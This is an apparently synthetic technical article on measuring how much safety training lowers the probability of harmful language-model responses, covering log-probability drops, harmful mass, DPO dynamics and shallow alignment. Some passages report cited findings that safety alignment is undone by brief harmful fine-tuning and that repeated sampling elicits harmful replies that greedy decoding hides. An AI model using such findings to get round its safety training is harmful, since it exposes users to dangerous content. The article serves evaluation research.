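# How to measure how much safety training lowers the likelihood of harmful responses

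## What a reduction in harmful-response likelihood can mean

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Safety training is the part of this further training meant to make harmful responses, such as instructions for a weapon or a ready-to-send phishing email, less likely. It may consist of supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences, or direct training on pairs of better and worse responses. Published estimates of the reduction range from a few percentage points to more than ten orders of magnitude. Much of that spread arises because researchers measure different things and call all of them "the reduction".

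### How a model gives a response a probability

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

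Here π is the model, x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09.

A tiny probability for one particular harmful text is no evidence of safety, because the exact wording of the refusal a user actually receives will often have a tiny probability too. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast with length. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 10⁻³⁰. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens in Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. Alignment training cut that number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the first few positions sometimes from about 12 to about 1.2. If a model had only 1.2 effective options at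 every step, which is close to deterministic, a typical 100-token response would still have a probability of about 1 in 83 million. At 2.4 options, the probability would be about 1 in 10³⁸.

Response probabilities are so small that researchers work with their logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat. Dividing a drop in nats by 2.303 converts it into powers of ten.

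| Drop in log-probability | The probability falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.1 |
| 0.69 nats | 2 |
| 1 nat | 2.7 |
| 2.3 nats | 10 |
| 6.9 nats | 1,000 |
| 23 nats | 10¹⁰ |
| 69 nats | 10³⁰ |

The factor by which a text's probability changes depends only on the difference in its log-probability. A text that goes from −69 to −92 nats has become about ten billion times less likely. Describing this as "a one-third change in log-probability" would be arithmetically true but wouldn't show how much less likely the text has become.

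### Scoring a text and sampling one

Evaluators can learn about these probabilities by scoring or by sampling. To score a text, they feed the model a fixed response and read off the probability it gives each token. The result is exact for that one text, even at 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for any feasible amount of sampling to detect. To sample, they let the model write its own response and have a judge (a classifier or another language model) label it harmful or not. Each sample yields only a yes or no, so a thousand samples will rarely distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁵ from zero.

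In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used both scoring and sampling on questions about dangerous substances. For chlorine gas, they scored the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, then of only the most informative word in that sentence, and separately checked how often sampled responses contained the word. Scoring the sentence takes one pass through the network, but they caution that the sentence's probability may not reflect how likely the model is to produce useful instructions in some other wording. Sampling comes closer to measuring that likelihood but takes far more compute, so most of their experiments used scoring.

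### The three quantities

The first quantity that papers report is the log-likelihood drop of particular texts. It is the log-probability of a text under the comparison model (the model without the safety training under study) minus its log-probability under the safety-trained model:

$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\log \pi_{\text{comp}}(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{safe}}(y\mid x)$$

A positive value means the text became less likely. The result depends on which texts are scored and, for long texts, on whether the score is a sum or an average over tokens.

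The second is the change in harmful mass, the total probability that a sampled response to a given prompt is harmful:

$$H(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability of a query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues call it query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

The probability of a harmful response can be computed exactly only in toy cases. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, did this with DistilGPT2, a small older model. They gave it the prompt "This man is a", allowed at most two output tokens, and counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. One evaluation of the model gives the probability that the first token is bad. Another evaluation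 for each of the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens gives the probability that the second token is bad. The total is the probability of a bad first token plus the sum, over all acceptable first tokens, of the probability of that token times the probability that a bad one follows it. A third token would require about 2.5 billion evaluations. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that for responses of normal length, the possible sequences soon outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. In practice, the probability therefore has to be estimated by sampling.

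The toy case also showed that an average over typical behaviour can miss differences in rare outputs. Several training methods ended with nearly identical average reward but different total probabilities of bad outputs.

The third quantity, which most safety benchmarks report, is the change in the share of prompts that get a harmful response in one try. The try may be a random sample or the output of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response per prompt. With one random sample per prompt, the expected share equals the harmful mass averaged over prompts, but this doesn't hold for greedy decoding.

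An invented example with two prompts shows how much the three can differ. Each prompt has only three possible replies, each one token long, so the greedy response is the most probable reply.

| Prompt and reply | Comparison model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: refusal | 0.60 | 0.64995 |
| Prompt 1: harmful reply A | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Prompt 1: harmful reply B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Prompt 2: refusal | 0.45 | 0.50 |
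| Prompt 2: harmful reply A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prompt 2: harmful reply B | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If the dataset happens to contain reply A, the measured drop is 6.9 nats on the first prompt and zero on the second. The mean is 3.45 nats, which would be reported as harmful text becoming about 30 times less likely. The total probability of harmful replies falls from 0.40 to 0.35 on the first prompt and from 0.55 to 0.50 on the second, so a user who samples one reply to each prompt gets harmful replies 42.5% of the time instead of 47.5%. Under greedy decoding, the comparison model gives a harmful reply to one of the two prompts and the safety-trained model to neither, which looks like a complete fix. All of these figures are correct, but the first describes one string of text, the second how often users will get harmful replies, and the third which reply greedy decoding selects.

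Real models show the same gap between greedy results and the probability mass on harmful responses. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, but 74.0% produced at least one harmful response when the researchers drew 10,000 samples per request. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding rates were 1.6% and 63.9%. Scholten and colleagues compared greedy decoding with 1,024 samples for a query from JailbreakBench. In all three models they tested, the average toxicity of the samples was well above that of the greedy response.

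Whether a small remaining probability of harmful responses matters depends on how many queries the model receives. If the probability is one in a million per query, a single tester will almost certainly never see a harmful response, but a service that handles a million such queries a day should expect about one daily.

### KL divergence, and how the drop relates to harmful mass

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is the average log-ratio between them over samples from the first:

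$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is never negative, it is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

If P is the comparison model and Q the safety-trained model, the log-ratio inside the sum is the log-likelihood drop. The average drop over the comparison model's own samples is therefore a KL divergence, which is positive after any training that changes the model's outputs, even fine-tuning on cooking recipes. *From r to Q* (2024) uses this identity to explain why likelihoods tend to fall during preference training.

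Restricting the average to the harmful samples helps, though not entirely. Splitting each probability into the harmful mass and the share of that mass that falls on the given text yields

$$\text{mean drop}=\log\frac{H_{\text{comp}}(x)}{H_{\text{safe}}(x)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{harm}}\,\|\,Q_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

where the last term compares how the two models spread their probability among harmful responses. Since that term cannot be negative, the mean drop on the comparison model's harmful samples is at least as large as the fall in log harmful mass, and it may be much larger. For the first prompt in the invented example the mean drop is 0.86 nats and the fall in log harmful mass is 0.13. The inequality holds only for texts sampled from the comparison model. Texts that a person or a third model wrote come with no such guarantee in either direction.

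### The DPO loss and what it leaves open

Direct preference optimization (DPO) deserves its own treatment because it works on the very log-probabilities that a measurer would later score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training data are triples of a prompt x, a chosen response and a rejected response. In safety data the rejected response is often the harmful one. The loss for one triple is

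$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta g),\qquad g=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}$$

with σ the logistic function, c the chosen response, r the rejected one, π with subscript θ the model in training, and g the gap: how much further apart the two log-probabilities are than in the reference model, π with subscript ref. The reference model is a frozen earlier model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which DPO starts. Beta comes from the underlying objective, which rewards preferred responses and subtracts beta times the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. A larger beta penalizes movement away from the reference more heavily. In the loss it sets how wide a gap is enough: at a beta of 0.1 a gap of 20 nats brings the loss down to 0.13, and at 0.5 a gap of 4 nats does the same.

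Now take the reference model as the comparison model. The gap g then equals the log-likelihood drop of the rejected response minus the drop of the chosen one, and nothing else enters the loss. With beta at 0.1, all of the following give the same value of 0.13:

- the rejected response drops by 20 nats and the chosen one stays put
- the rejected response drops by 70 nats and the chosen one by 50
- the rejected response drops by 2 nats and the chosen one gains 18

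Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one constraint on two unknowns. In their numerical example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. The loss (in a variant with a finite optimum) requires only that the chosen response end up 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, although the rejected response has become twice as likely. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0002 also satisfy it, and there both responses have become less likely. (The paper prints 0.001 instead of 0.004, which does not fit the 20-to-1 ratio.) Ordinary DPO has no finite optimum for the gap, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so in practice training ends when someone stops it.

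Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how both responses commonly lose probability, the rejected one more than the chosen one. One reason is that if developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble the reference model's own samples. By the KL identity, their average log-probability then has to fall once training moves the model away from the reference.

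Training that makes some responses less likely must make others more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the chosen refusals to harmful responses that the pairs did not cover. Preference training can thus lower its loss while the total probability of harmful responses rises. A large drop in the probability of a DPO dataset's rejected responses is evidence that the training ran, but only weak evidence about that total.

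### The choices, in order

Someone who sets out to measure a reduction has to settle these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which harmful texts to score, and who or what wrote them. If one of the two models did, the write-up has to name it.
2. Whether to sum log-probabilities over the response, average them per token, or look at individual tokens.
3. Which earlier model to compare against. The pretrained base model, the supervised fine-tuned model and the model just before safety training give different answers.
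4. How to format the prompt, including the chat template, the special tokens and fixed text that mark the user's and the assistant's turns.
5. Whether to estimate harmful mass as well, with how many samples and which judge.
6. How to check the result against what the model does when it generates freely.

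## Choosing which harmful texts to score

A request for a phishing email has far more possible harmful answers than anyone could score, so evaluators have to pick a few to represent the rest. Their choice can change the measured reduction by many orders of magnitude, even when both models and all the prompts stay the same.

### Where the texts come from

An on-policy text is a response sampled from one of the two models under comparison. "On-policy" by itself is therefore ambiguous, and a write-up has to name the model. An off-policy text is one that a person or some third model wrote. Researchers use five sources:

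| Texts | What they cost | What the drop on them tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful samples from the comparison model | Sampling plus a judge; cheap if that model often complies | Whether training suppressed what the earlier model used to write |
| Harmful samples from the safety-trained model | Sampling plus a judge; expensive, because harmful samples are rare | Whether the harmful responses that survive are any rarer than before |
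| Rejected responses from a preference dataset | A download and one scoring pass | How far training pushed down text of the kind in that dataset |
| Harmful answers by a person or a third model | Writing or generating them once | How the same fixed texts fare under many different models |
| Fixed target strings, such as an opening phrase that signals compliance | One short scoring pass per prompt | How likely that exact string is |

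Finding a harmful response by sampling from the safety-trained model takes more samples as the model gets safer. If the model's harmful mass on a prompt is 0.006, about one sample in 167 is harmful. If it is 10⁻⁵, finding one takes about 100,000 samples, and a judge has to read them all. Those judged samples also give a direct estimate of the harmful mass.

Rejected responses are easy to collect, but they need filtering for harm first because a response can be rejected for other reasons. Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human judgements about replies, covers ordinary helpfulness as well as harmlessness. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche, 2026) prints a sample pair from it about how to play horseshoes, and neither reply is harmful. Held-out pairs are the better choice because, if training used the same pairs, the drop in the likelihood of their rejected responses also partly measures how well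 the model fitted its training data.

Different groups can score the same strings if the answers come from a third model. Fixed target strings have the same advantage, and Jones and colleagues used such a string as a proxy when they forecast rare behaviour. But the two models being compared may both be very unlikely to write either kind of text.

### What the average drop measures

A harmful text's probability is, as before, the model's harmful mass times the text's share of it. With P_harm for the comparison model's shares and Q_harm for the safety-trained model's, the drop on a single text is

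$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\log\frac{H_{\text{comp}}(x)}{H_{\text{safe}}(x)}+\log\frac{P_{\text{harm}}(y)}{Q_{\text{harm}}(y)}$$

The first term is the log of the true reduction, which is the same for every harmful response to the prompt. The second term is the error from using this one text to represent all of them, and it is zero if training scaled the probability of every harmful text by the same factor.

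What happens to the error in an average depends on who wrote the texts. Over the comparison model's harmful samples it averages to the KL divergence of Q_harm from P_harm, as the previous section showed, so the mean drop is too large or exactly right. Over the safety-trained model's harmful samples the sign flips:

$$\text{mean drop}=\log\frac{H_{\text{comp}}(x)}{H_{\text{safe}}(x)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_{\text{harm}}\,\|\,P_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

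Here the mean drop is too small or exactly right. For harmful texts from some other writer, with distribution W, the average error is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(W\,\|\,Q_{\text{harm}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(W\,\|\,P_{\text{harm}})$$

and this can have either sign. It is positive if the outside texts resemble the comparison model's harmful responses more closely than the trained model's, and negative in the opposite case. Without samples from the two models there is no way to tell which case applies.

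Suppose a prompt has only two harmful responses, A and B:

| Text | Before training | After training | Falls by a factor of | Drop in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 4,000 | 8.29 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.0059 | 34 | 3.52 |
| Both together | 0.6 | 0.006 | 100 | 4.61 |

The true reduction is 100-fold, but a correctly calculated mean drop can be much larger or smaller, depending on which model's harmful samples are scored. The mean drop is 6.70 nats, or about 815-fold, over the comparison model's harmful samples, because two-thirds of them are A. It is only 3.60 nats, or about 37-fold, over the trained model's harmful samples, because 59 of every 60 are B.

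Apart from sampling error and errors by the judge, the true reduction always lies between the two averages, so scoring both sets gives a lower and an upper bound, here 37-fold and 815-fold. The gap between them also shows how much training changed the mix of harmful responses. If the two averages nearly agree, either one is a good estimate of the true reduction.

A third harmful text, from an outside writer, might have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ before training and 10⁻²⁰ after. A paper could truthfully report that its probability fell by a factor of ten billion, but this changes the harmful mass by less than one part in a billion. In the identity, the drop is 23.0 nats, of which 4.6 are the true reduction and 18.4 are error. An outside text's probability could also rise from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹², which would look like a hundred-million-fold increase in harm but matter just as little.

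Averaging log reductions over prompts can overstate the improvement. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful response from 0.5 to 0.0005 on one prompt and leaves it at 0.5 on another. The mean log reduction corresponds to a 32-fold fall, but a user who sends both prompts gets harmful responses about half as often as before. The average can also miss prompts where training made the model worse. A prompt that the comparison model always refuses yields no harmful samples from that model, so it is left out of the average, even if the safety-trained model has started to comply with it.

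### Averaging ratios instead of logarithms

With the comparison model's harmful samples, the bias goes away if the measurer averages the probability ratios (trained over comparison) and takes the logarithm only at the end:

$$\frac{H_{\text{safe}}(x)}{H_{\text{comp}}(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{harm}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{comp}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This holds because each sample is drawn in proportion to its probability under the comparison model, which cancels the denominator of its ratio and leaves the sum of the trained model's harmful probabilities. In the example, two-thirds of the samples have a ratio of 0.00025 and one-third have a ratio of 0.0295. The average is 0.01, which matches the true 100-fold reduction.

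The drawback is high variance, because the few texts with the smallest drops largely determine the average. Here, text B supplies 98% of it. Even in this mild case, it takes about 190 harmful samples to reduce the standard error to 10% of the estimate. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long, and their drops can differ by tens of nats. The average may then depend almost entirely on one sample, or the samples may include none of the texts that matter.

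Harmful texts sampled from the comparison model can miss a wording that training makes more likely. Suppose the comparison model gives ordinary harmful wordings a total probability of 0.6 and one odd wording a probability of one in a million. Training removes the ordinary wordings almost completely but raises the odd one to 0.006, so the true reduction is 100-fold. A set of 1,000 harmful samples from the comparison model has about one chance in 600 of containing the odd wording. Without it, we would estimate that training had eliminated almost all harmful responses, and the standard error computed from those samples would not reveal the mistake.

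Judging errors matter more here than for the mean drop. If a judge mislabels one refusal as harmful in a set of 1,000 samples, and training made that refusal ten times as likely, that sample alone adds 0.01 to the average, as much as all the harmful texts in the example combined. The texts with the smallest drops are worth checking by hand.

The formulas also assume that samples follow the model's own probabilities, which common generation settings distort. Mouiche, for example, generated answers for a quality comparison with a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and a top-p of 0.9, which discards the least likely ones. Those settings are reasonable for judging answers, but they change the distribution the texts come from, so neither the ratio formula nor the bracket holds. Samples for scoring should be generated at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded.

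### Why preference training moves texts unevenly

The error terms matter because DPO does not lower the probabilities of all harmful texts by similar factors. This is partly because of how a model turns scores into probabilities. The network computes a score for each possible next token, exponentiates it and divides by the total over all tokens, an operation called softmax. A training step that lowers the log-probability of one token reduces that token's score and raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score of the most likely of them increases the most.

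Take four possible tokens and one gradient step of size 1 on the scores:

| Token | Before the step | After pushing down token 4 | After pushing down token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.0999 | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00011 |

Pushing down token 4, which was already very unlikely, also lowers the probabilities of tokens 2 and 3, and nearly all of the lost probability goes to token 1. Pushing down token 1, which is likely, raises the other three. For small steps, another token gains probability only if its probability plus that of the pushed-down token exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens, which is 0.54 here.

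Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent (training steps that lower a text's probability). According to Mouiche, Ren and Sutherland showed that the effect appears even in multiclass logistic regression, so it does not depend on anything specific to large language models.

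The table also shows why the source of the rejected responses matters. A response sampled from the model in training consists mostly of tokens that the model finds fairly likely, closer to the last column. An off-policy response usually contains some very unlikely tokens, closer to the middle column. DPO doesn't adjust for this difference. Mouiche points out that the loss pushes the chosen and rejected log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal strength, which depends only on the gap between them. If the gap is the same, a rejected response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ gets the same push as one with probability 10⁻⁴. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, also links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small.

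Squeezing moves probability from the rejected responses to the output the model already found most probable. This makes the model safer if that output is a refusal, but if it is a compliant answer, training can raise the total probability of harmful responses even as the rejected ones become much less likely. Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates fell after DPO, which shows that probability can move toward compliance instead of refusal.

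Similarity between texts matters as well. Ren splits the influence of one training example on another into three factors: how similar the network treats the two as being, the normalization, and the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target. For DPO, a first-order calculation makes the role of similarity visible. Let v stand for the gradient of a text's log-probability with respect to the network's parameters. One step on a pair with chosen response c and rejected response r then changes the log-probability of any text y by roughly

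$$\delta\log\pi(y\mid x)\approx s\,\big(v_y\cdot v_c-v_y\cdot v_r\big)$$

with s a positive step size. Mouiche works this out for the chosen and rejected responses themselves. If y is the chosen response, it loses probability whenever its overlap with the rejected one exceeds its own squared gradient. A harmful text outside the dataset falls if it resembles the rejected response more than the chosen one in this sense, and otherwise it stays put or rises. So a measurer who scores texts written in the style of the rejected responses will tend to find large drops.

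Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, give a different explanation for why the probabilities of rejected responses fall so far. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and find that the rejected response's derivative is larger by a factor of the chosen probability divided by the rejected probability. If the chosen response is a thousand times as likely, the rejected response's derivative is a thousand times as large, and it grows without limit as the rejected probability approaches zero. The algebra is right, but the derivatives are this large only when taken with respect to raw probabilities.

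The two derivatives with respect to log-probability are equal and opposite, and both shrink as the gap widens. Yan and colleagues find in their appendix that the token-level gradients of the two responses have the same scale. So their argument alone doesn't explain why the log-probability of rejected responses falls further.

Their toy experiment is more useful for measurement. A small network chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. Early in training, the chosen responses become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, both become less likely, and the two unseen responses become more likely. If those two were harmful, scoring only the rejected responses would show an enormous reduction even though harmful responses had become more likely overall. The shift was mildest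 in the setting that imitates on-policy data, where the chosen and rejected responses started at a probability of 0.12 each, compared with 0.02 in the off-policy setting.

### Measured drops on different kinds of text

Yan and colleagues also trained two real models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, with DPO on answers to mathematics problems. They varied who wrote the chosen and rejected answers. The drops below are in nats per token and are calculated from their log-probabilities before and after training. A negative drop means the text became more likely.

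| Chosen / rejected answers written by | 13B chosen | 13B rejected | 33B chosen | 33B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B / Baichuan2-33B | 0.0500 | 0.0589 | 0.0026 | 0.0036 |
| Dataset / Baichuan2-33B | −0.0511 | 0.3055 | −0.1580 | 0.0729 |
| Baichuan2-33B / Qwen | −0.0675 | 0.1738 | −0.0021 | 0.3129 |
| Dataset / Qwen | −0.0851 | 0.1155 | −0.0565 | 0.0783 |

For the 33B model, the drop in log-likelihood on rejected answers ranges from 0.0036 to 0.3129 nats per token. Over a 200-token answer, the likelihood falls by a factor of about 2 at the low end and about 10^27 at the high end, with the same base model and training method. The data don't isolate the effect of which texts are scored, because the training pairs also change from row to row. The rejected answers also contain wrong mathematics rather than harmful content.

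The 13B columns also call for caution, because Yan and colleagues treat the 33B model's answers as on-policy for the 13B model, reasoning that both models learned from the same data. But before DPO, the 13B model's log-probability for those answers was over half a nat per token lower than the 33B model's, which makes a 100-token answer about 10²⁴ times less likely under the 13B model. The answers are therefore off-policy by the definition used here. This may be why the 13B model's largest drop is on rejected answers labelled on-policy.

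A larger drop did not indicate better training, either. The first row has the smallest drops on rejected answers but the best results on the MATH test questions. For the 13B model, the share of answers with full marks rose from 6.0% to 7.9% in that row and fell to between 3.2% and 4.8% in the other three.

Mouiche scored a wider range of texts, following a protocol from Ren and Sutherland. The evaluation set includes the chosen and rejected responses, rewordings of each, and irrelevant material such as unrelated sentences and answers with their words in random order. None of the extra texts are training targets. The values below are changes in log-probability, in nats, for Pythia-410M (a small open model) after standard DPO on Anthropic-HH, relative to its supervised fine-tuned starting point. Negative values are decreases.

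| Text | Current version of the paper | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | −11.90 | −10.72 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 | −25.73 |
| Most probable output ("argmax") | +5.85 | +6.11 |
| Remainder of the distribution | −24.76 | −27.75 |
| "Others" | −27.55 | −28.11 |

The appendix defines "others" as the mean change over the unrelated and scrambled texts, with log-probabilities summed over tokens. The paper doesn't define "remainder", which may average over a different mix of texts. That would explain why it differs from "others", but the paper gives no way to check. The paper doesn't define "argmax" either, so it is unclear whether the 5.85 nats belong to one complete response or to the top token at each position. The figure for the chosen responses is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because in a sensitivity analysis with the same stated training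 budget, their log-probability fell by only 4.84 nats under standard DPO.

Even with those doubts, it is useful to compare the rejected responses with irrelevant texts. The rejected responses became about 280 billion times less likely, but the likelihood of unrelated and scrambled texts fell slightly more. These figures therefore give no sign that the training specifically targeted the rejected responses. Someone who had scored only those responses would have reported the drop as eleven orders of magnitude of suppression.

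The choice of model matters just as much. Mouiche reports that standard DPO lowered the log-likelihood of rejected responses by 30.47 nats for Qwen-0.5B, 10.45 nats for Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.88 nats (a factor of 2.4) for LLaMA-7B. Mouiche's own method puts less weight on lowering the likelihood of rejected responses that are already unlikely, and it reduced the fall for Pythia-410M from 26.35 nats to between 7 and 8. In small pilot comparisons of 30 prompts each, judges still found the resulting models' answers closer to a reference answer more often than those of counterparts trained without this change.

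Researchers can also score two kinds of control text: harmless answers to the same prompts, and scrambled text of the same length. This takes one more scoring pass, and they can then report how much the likelihood of all three kinds of text drops. If the likelihood of the harmful texts falls no further than that of the scrambled ones, the most likely explanation is that training narrowed the model's output in general.

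## Summing, averaging or looking token by token

Scoring a text yields one log-probability per token, so a 300-token phishing email gives 300 numbers from each model. There are four common ways to combine them:

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \bar S=\frac{S}{T},\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{-\bar S},\qquad S_k=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Only the sequence log-probability S gives the probability of the whole text. The score on the first k tokens, S_k, gives the probability that a response opens with those tokens, whatever comes after them.

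The length-normalized log-probability describes a typical token. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is not the probability of anything the model might write. Perplexity expresses the same information as the number of equally likely options per token that would give the same average. A small difference in perplexity can correspond to an enormous difference in probability. If training raises a text's perplexity from 3.0 to 3.3, its log-probability falls by an average of 0.095 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, the total drop is about 48 nats, which makes the text about 5 × 10²⁰ times less likely.

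A method can use both sums and averages. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* keeps DPO's summed log-ratios in its loss but uses the average to decide whether a rejected response is already so unlikely that its term should count for less. A single threshold on the average can work for responses of any length, whereas a threshold on the sum would class almost every long response as unlikely.

### Two responses that change places

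Suppose safety training lowers the log-likelihood of two harmful responses. Response 1 has 50 tokens and loses 10 nats, all in its first five tokens. Response 2 has 500 tokens and loses 0.05 nats on each of them.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed drop | 10 nats | 25 nats |
| The text's probability falls by a factor of | 22,000 | 72 billion |
| Average drop per token | 0.2 nats | 0.05 nats |
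| Perplexity rises by | 22% | 5% |
| Drop over the first five tokens | 10 nats | 0.25 nats |
| Drop over all later tokens | 0 nats | 24.75 nats |

Training suppressed response 2 more as measured by the sum, but response 1 four times as much as measured by the average. The ranking by average depends on response 1 being short. If the same opening loss of 10 nats occurred in a 500-token text, the average would be 0.02 nats per token, less than half of response 2's figure, even though training would have lowered the opening's probability by the same factor.

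The change in harmful mass depends on where the lost probability went. Response 1's loss applies to every response with the same opening, so if training left the continuations alone, the total harmful mass starting with that opening also fell 22,000-fold. Response 2 lost about 5% of each token's probability to other tokens, and its summed drop is 25 nats whichever tokens gained it. If those tokens were synonyms and different punctuation, equally harmful paraphrases gained everything the original lost, so the harmful mass did not change and all 25 nats are error in the identity from the previous section. If they were words that turn the answer into a refusal, the reduction in harmful mass is real.

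### Where the change sits in real models

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how the difference between aligned and base models varies along a harmful response. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. They fed these answers to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and to the aligned chat version of each, and at every position computed the KL divergence of the aligned model's next-token distribution from the base model's. In both families the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

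In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues did the reverse and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. After six gradient steps, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's token distributions changed most at the first few tokens. This time they measured divergence along the fine-tuned model's own outputs, so the early peak doesn't depend on how GPT-3.5 opens an answer.

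KL divergence at a position differs from the drop in log-likelihood of the token there. Suppose the base model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.2, with "I" with probability 0.1, and with some third word otherwise. The aligned model opens with "I" 99% of the time and with "Sure" one time in 10,000. The KL divergence, taken in Qi and colleagues' direction, is 2.23 nats, while the drop on "Sure" is 7.6 nats. If training had lowered the probability of "Sure" to one in 100 million, the drop would be 16.8 nats and the KL divergence would still be 2.23, because it weights each token by its probability under the aligned model, and that probability is tiny for "Sure". A KL curve therefore shows where two models differ but not how much the probability of a harmful token fell.

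The same early peak appears in later work on ordinary chat models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI prompts. KL divergence was about 1.8 nats per token at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. Most of the total can still come from later tokens, even when the change per token is largest at the start. For example, if the early value applied to the first five tokens of a 200-token response and the late value to the other 195, the first five would contribute 9 nats and the rest about 98.

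Much of that later difference may have little to do with harm. Bach and colleagues also looked for tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned one, and the most frequent were punctuation, formatting marks and common words. For this analysis they compared the base Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier release, so some of the differences may come from the version change. A summed drop on a long harmful text probably includes a good deal of this change in style.

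Models that reason before they answer give a more mixed picture:

- Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt, on 500 harmful examples. A symmetric form of KL divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. Words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", had especially large values, and so did formatting marks. Both copies have the same weights, so the result shows where a safety instruction acts and only hints at where training would.
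- Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. Training had its main effect on the assessment and the decision. When the researchers forced the decision to "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training.
- Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models first on examples of safety reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. On safety prompts, KL divergence from the base model stayed high along the whole response. On general prompts it stayed low.

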